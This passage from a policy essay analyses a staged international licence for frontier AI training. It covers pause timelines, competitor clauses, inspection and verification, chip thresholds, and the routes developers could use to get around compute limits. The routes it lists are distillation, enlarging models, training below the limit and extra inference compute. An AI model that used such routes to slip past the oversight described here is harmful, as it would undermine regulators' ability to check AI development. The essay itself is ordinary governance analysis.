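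OpenAI made use of its 27 days. It had begun slowing down before the announcement, and in the same week a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI says that by the release it had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. But it had no written standard and no one outside the company to apply one. In the example, both are in place before day 0, so the pause on day 89 can be as short as 10 days.

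If the developer trained without interruption and then needed 27 days to release the model, as OpenAI did, release would come on day 117. The licence therefore adds 55 days, of which 24 are pauses in training and 31 come after training ends. The delay depends heavily on how fast the evaluators work. If each assessment took 30 days, which was roughly Anthropic's target under its old policy, release would slip to day 220.

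The same timetable could include a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, counted from the end of training, would end on day 128, when limited internal use begins anyway. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the November essay, reports that Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for legislation. A 60-day wait would end on day 174, so customers would have the model two days before the company's researchers could use it to build a successor.

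### What would happen to the competitor clauses

The companies' competitor clauses rest on the argument that one developer's caution achieves little while the others carry on. This argument would no longer apply under a treaty that bound every leading developer, because rivals would face the same pause at the same checkpoint.

Private contracts cannot replace a staged international licence. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories accept outside supervision by contract, and that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with those that don't. It concedes that stops on training and release would then bind only the first company to sign, and that a laboratory facing a stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It presents the contract as a first step while governments write the law.

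How many rivals a treaty has to bind depends on how long the delays are. In the example, a developer that worked on one model at a time would need 172 days per model instead of 117, so it would lose about 117 days a year against an unlicensed rival. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. On these figures, if a licence covered only one American company, that company would lose its lead within about a year. A licence that covered all American companies could run for roughly a year and a half to three years before Chinese developers caught up, if they maintained their pace. The United States could therefore license alone at first, but not for long.

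The treaty removes the reason for competitor clauses only if each side can check that the other is complying, which is much easier at some stages than at others. Release is public. A large pretraining run needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so inspectors who know where the chips are can look for it. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because many of the chips are running the model, as they would to serve customers. Internal use looks almost exactly like serving customers, and only someone inside the company can tell the difference. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down.

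The two most detailed proposals differ on who should carry out inspections. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese inspectors in the same data centre, with supervised access to code and training data. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to deal with their own companies, partly because states are believed to have used international nuclear inspections to learn technical secrets. Joint inspection gives each government direct evidence, but it exposes what the companies most want to protect and lets an inspector refuse a training run for commercial reasons. National inspection avoids both problems but requires each government to trust the other's regulator. A treaty could combine the two approaches, with joint inspectors counting chips and checking the size of training runs while national inspectors examine the models.

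The treaty would probably still contain a version of the competitor clause. Arms-control agreements usually let a state leave if its vital interests are at risk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Under a similar rule, a state could leave an AI treaty because a country outside it was about to build something dangerous. But the government would have to decide openly and give notice, whereas a company can now lower its precautions on its own judgment.

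### Objections and replies

A staged licence would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and an overworked authority could hold them back for much longer than 55 days. Some delay is intended. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Other delays depend on how the licence is designed. Anthropic suggests that one safety analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that developers would not need a new one for each release. Deadlines would also help, but there would need to be a rule for when the authority misses them. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming examiners with paperwork, and automatic refusal would reward the authority for working slowly. A compromise would let the developer continue at the stage it had already reached but not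 move to the next.

A staged licence could entrench incumbents, because a company with billions in the bank can leave chips idle for 24 days and a new one may not be able to. The companies asking for rules are also the ones ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. But Karpf agrees that the present race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, so the objection is more about who writes the rules than whether to have them. A few companies hold most of the technical knowledge of frontier models, and any standard-setter will have to draw on it. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, deals with a similar problem by giving environmental, social and economic members equal voting power.

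It is harder to avoid favouring the states that already lead in AI. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China initially make up the whole Executive Council, each with a veto. Other governments would have to accept limits that these two countries set and could relax. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who builds frontier AI.

The more a licence demands of applicants, the more reason other developers have to train in secret. The draft treaty therefore requires governments to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility that inspectors can visit. Training on a smaller group would be very slow, since even 16 H100s at full speed would need about a week for 10²² operations and about 1,800 years to train the model in the example.

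Better algorithms reduce that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five such years, the 1,800 years would shrink to about seven, and a cheat with ten undeclared groups of chips that could work together would need less than one. They propose restricting research into better methods as well, which they admit is normally a bad idea. A less drastic option would be chips that stop working unless someone renews their time-limited digital licence, though these still need research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An authority could also use such chips to enforce the stages directly, by issuing licences that expire at the next checkpoint.

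A treaty can take years to amend, and the same trend in algorithms would make any threshold fixed in its text too generous within a year or two. The draft treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. If one of them had just breached a stricter limit, it could restore the old one by refusing to approve the change. It would be safer to write the trend into the treaty, so that the limits fell every year unless the Council agreed to hold them.

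Lower limits on training would not be enough on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways around such limits, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can improve an existing model in a run below the limit, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its first training run, or use more computing power when running the model. Under a staged licence, all training on a model and its predecessors can count towards one total, which covers much of the first three. The fourth adds ability after training, so only the approvals for internal use and release would catch it.
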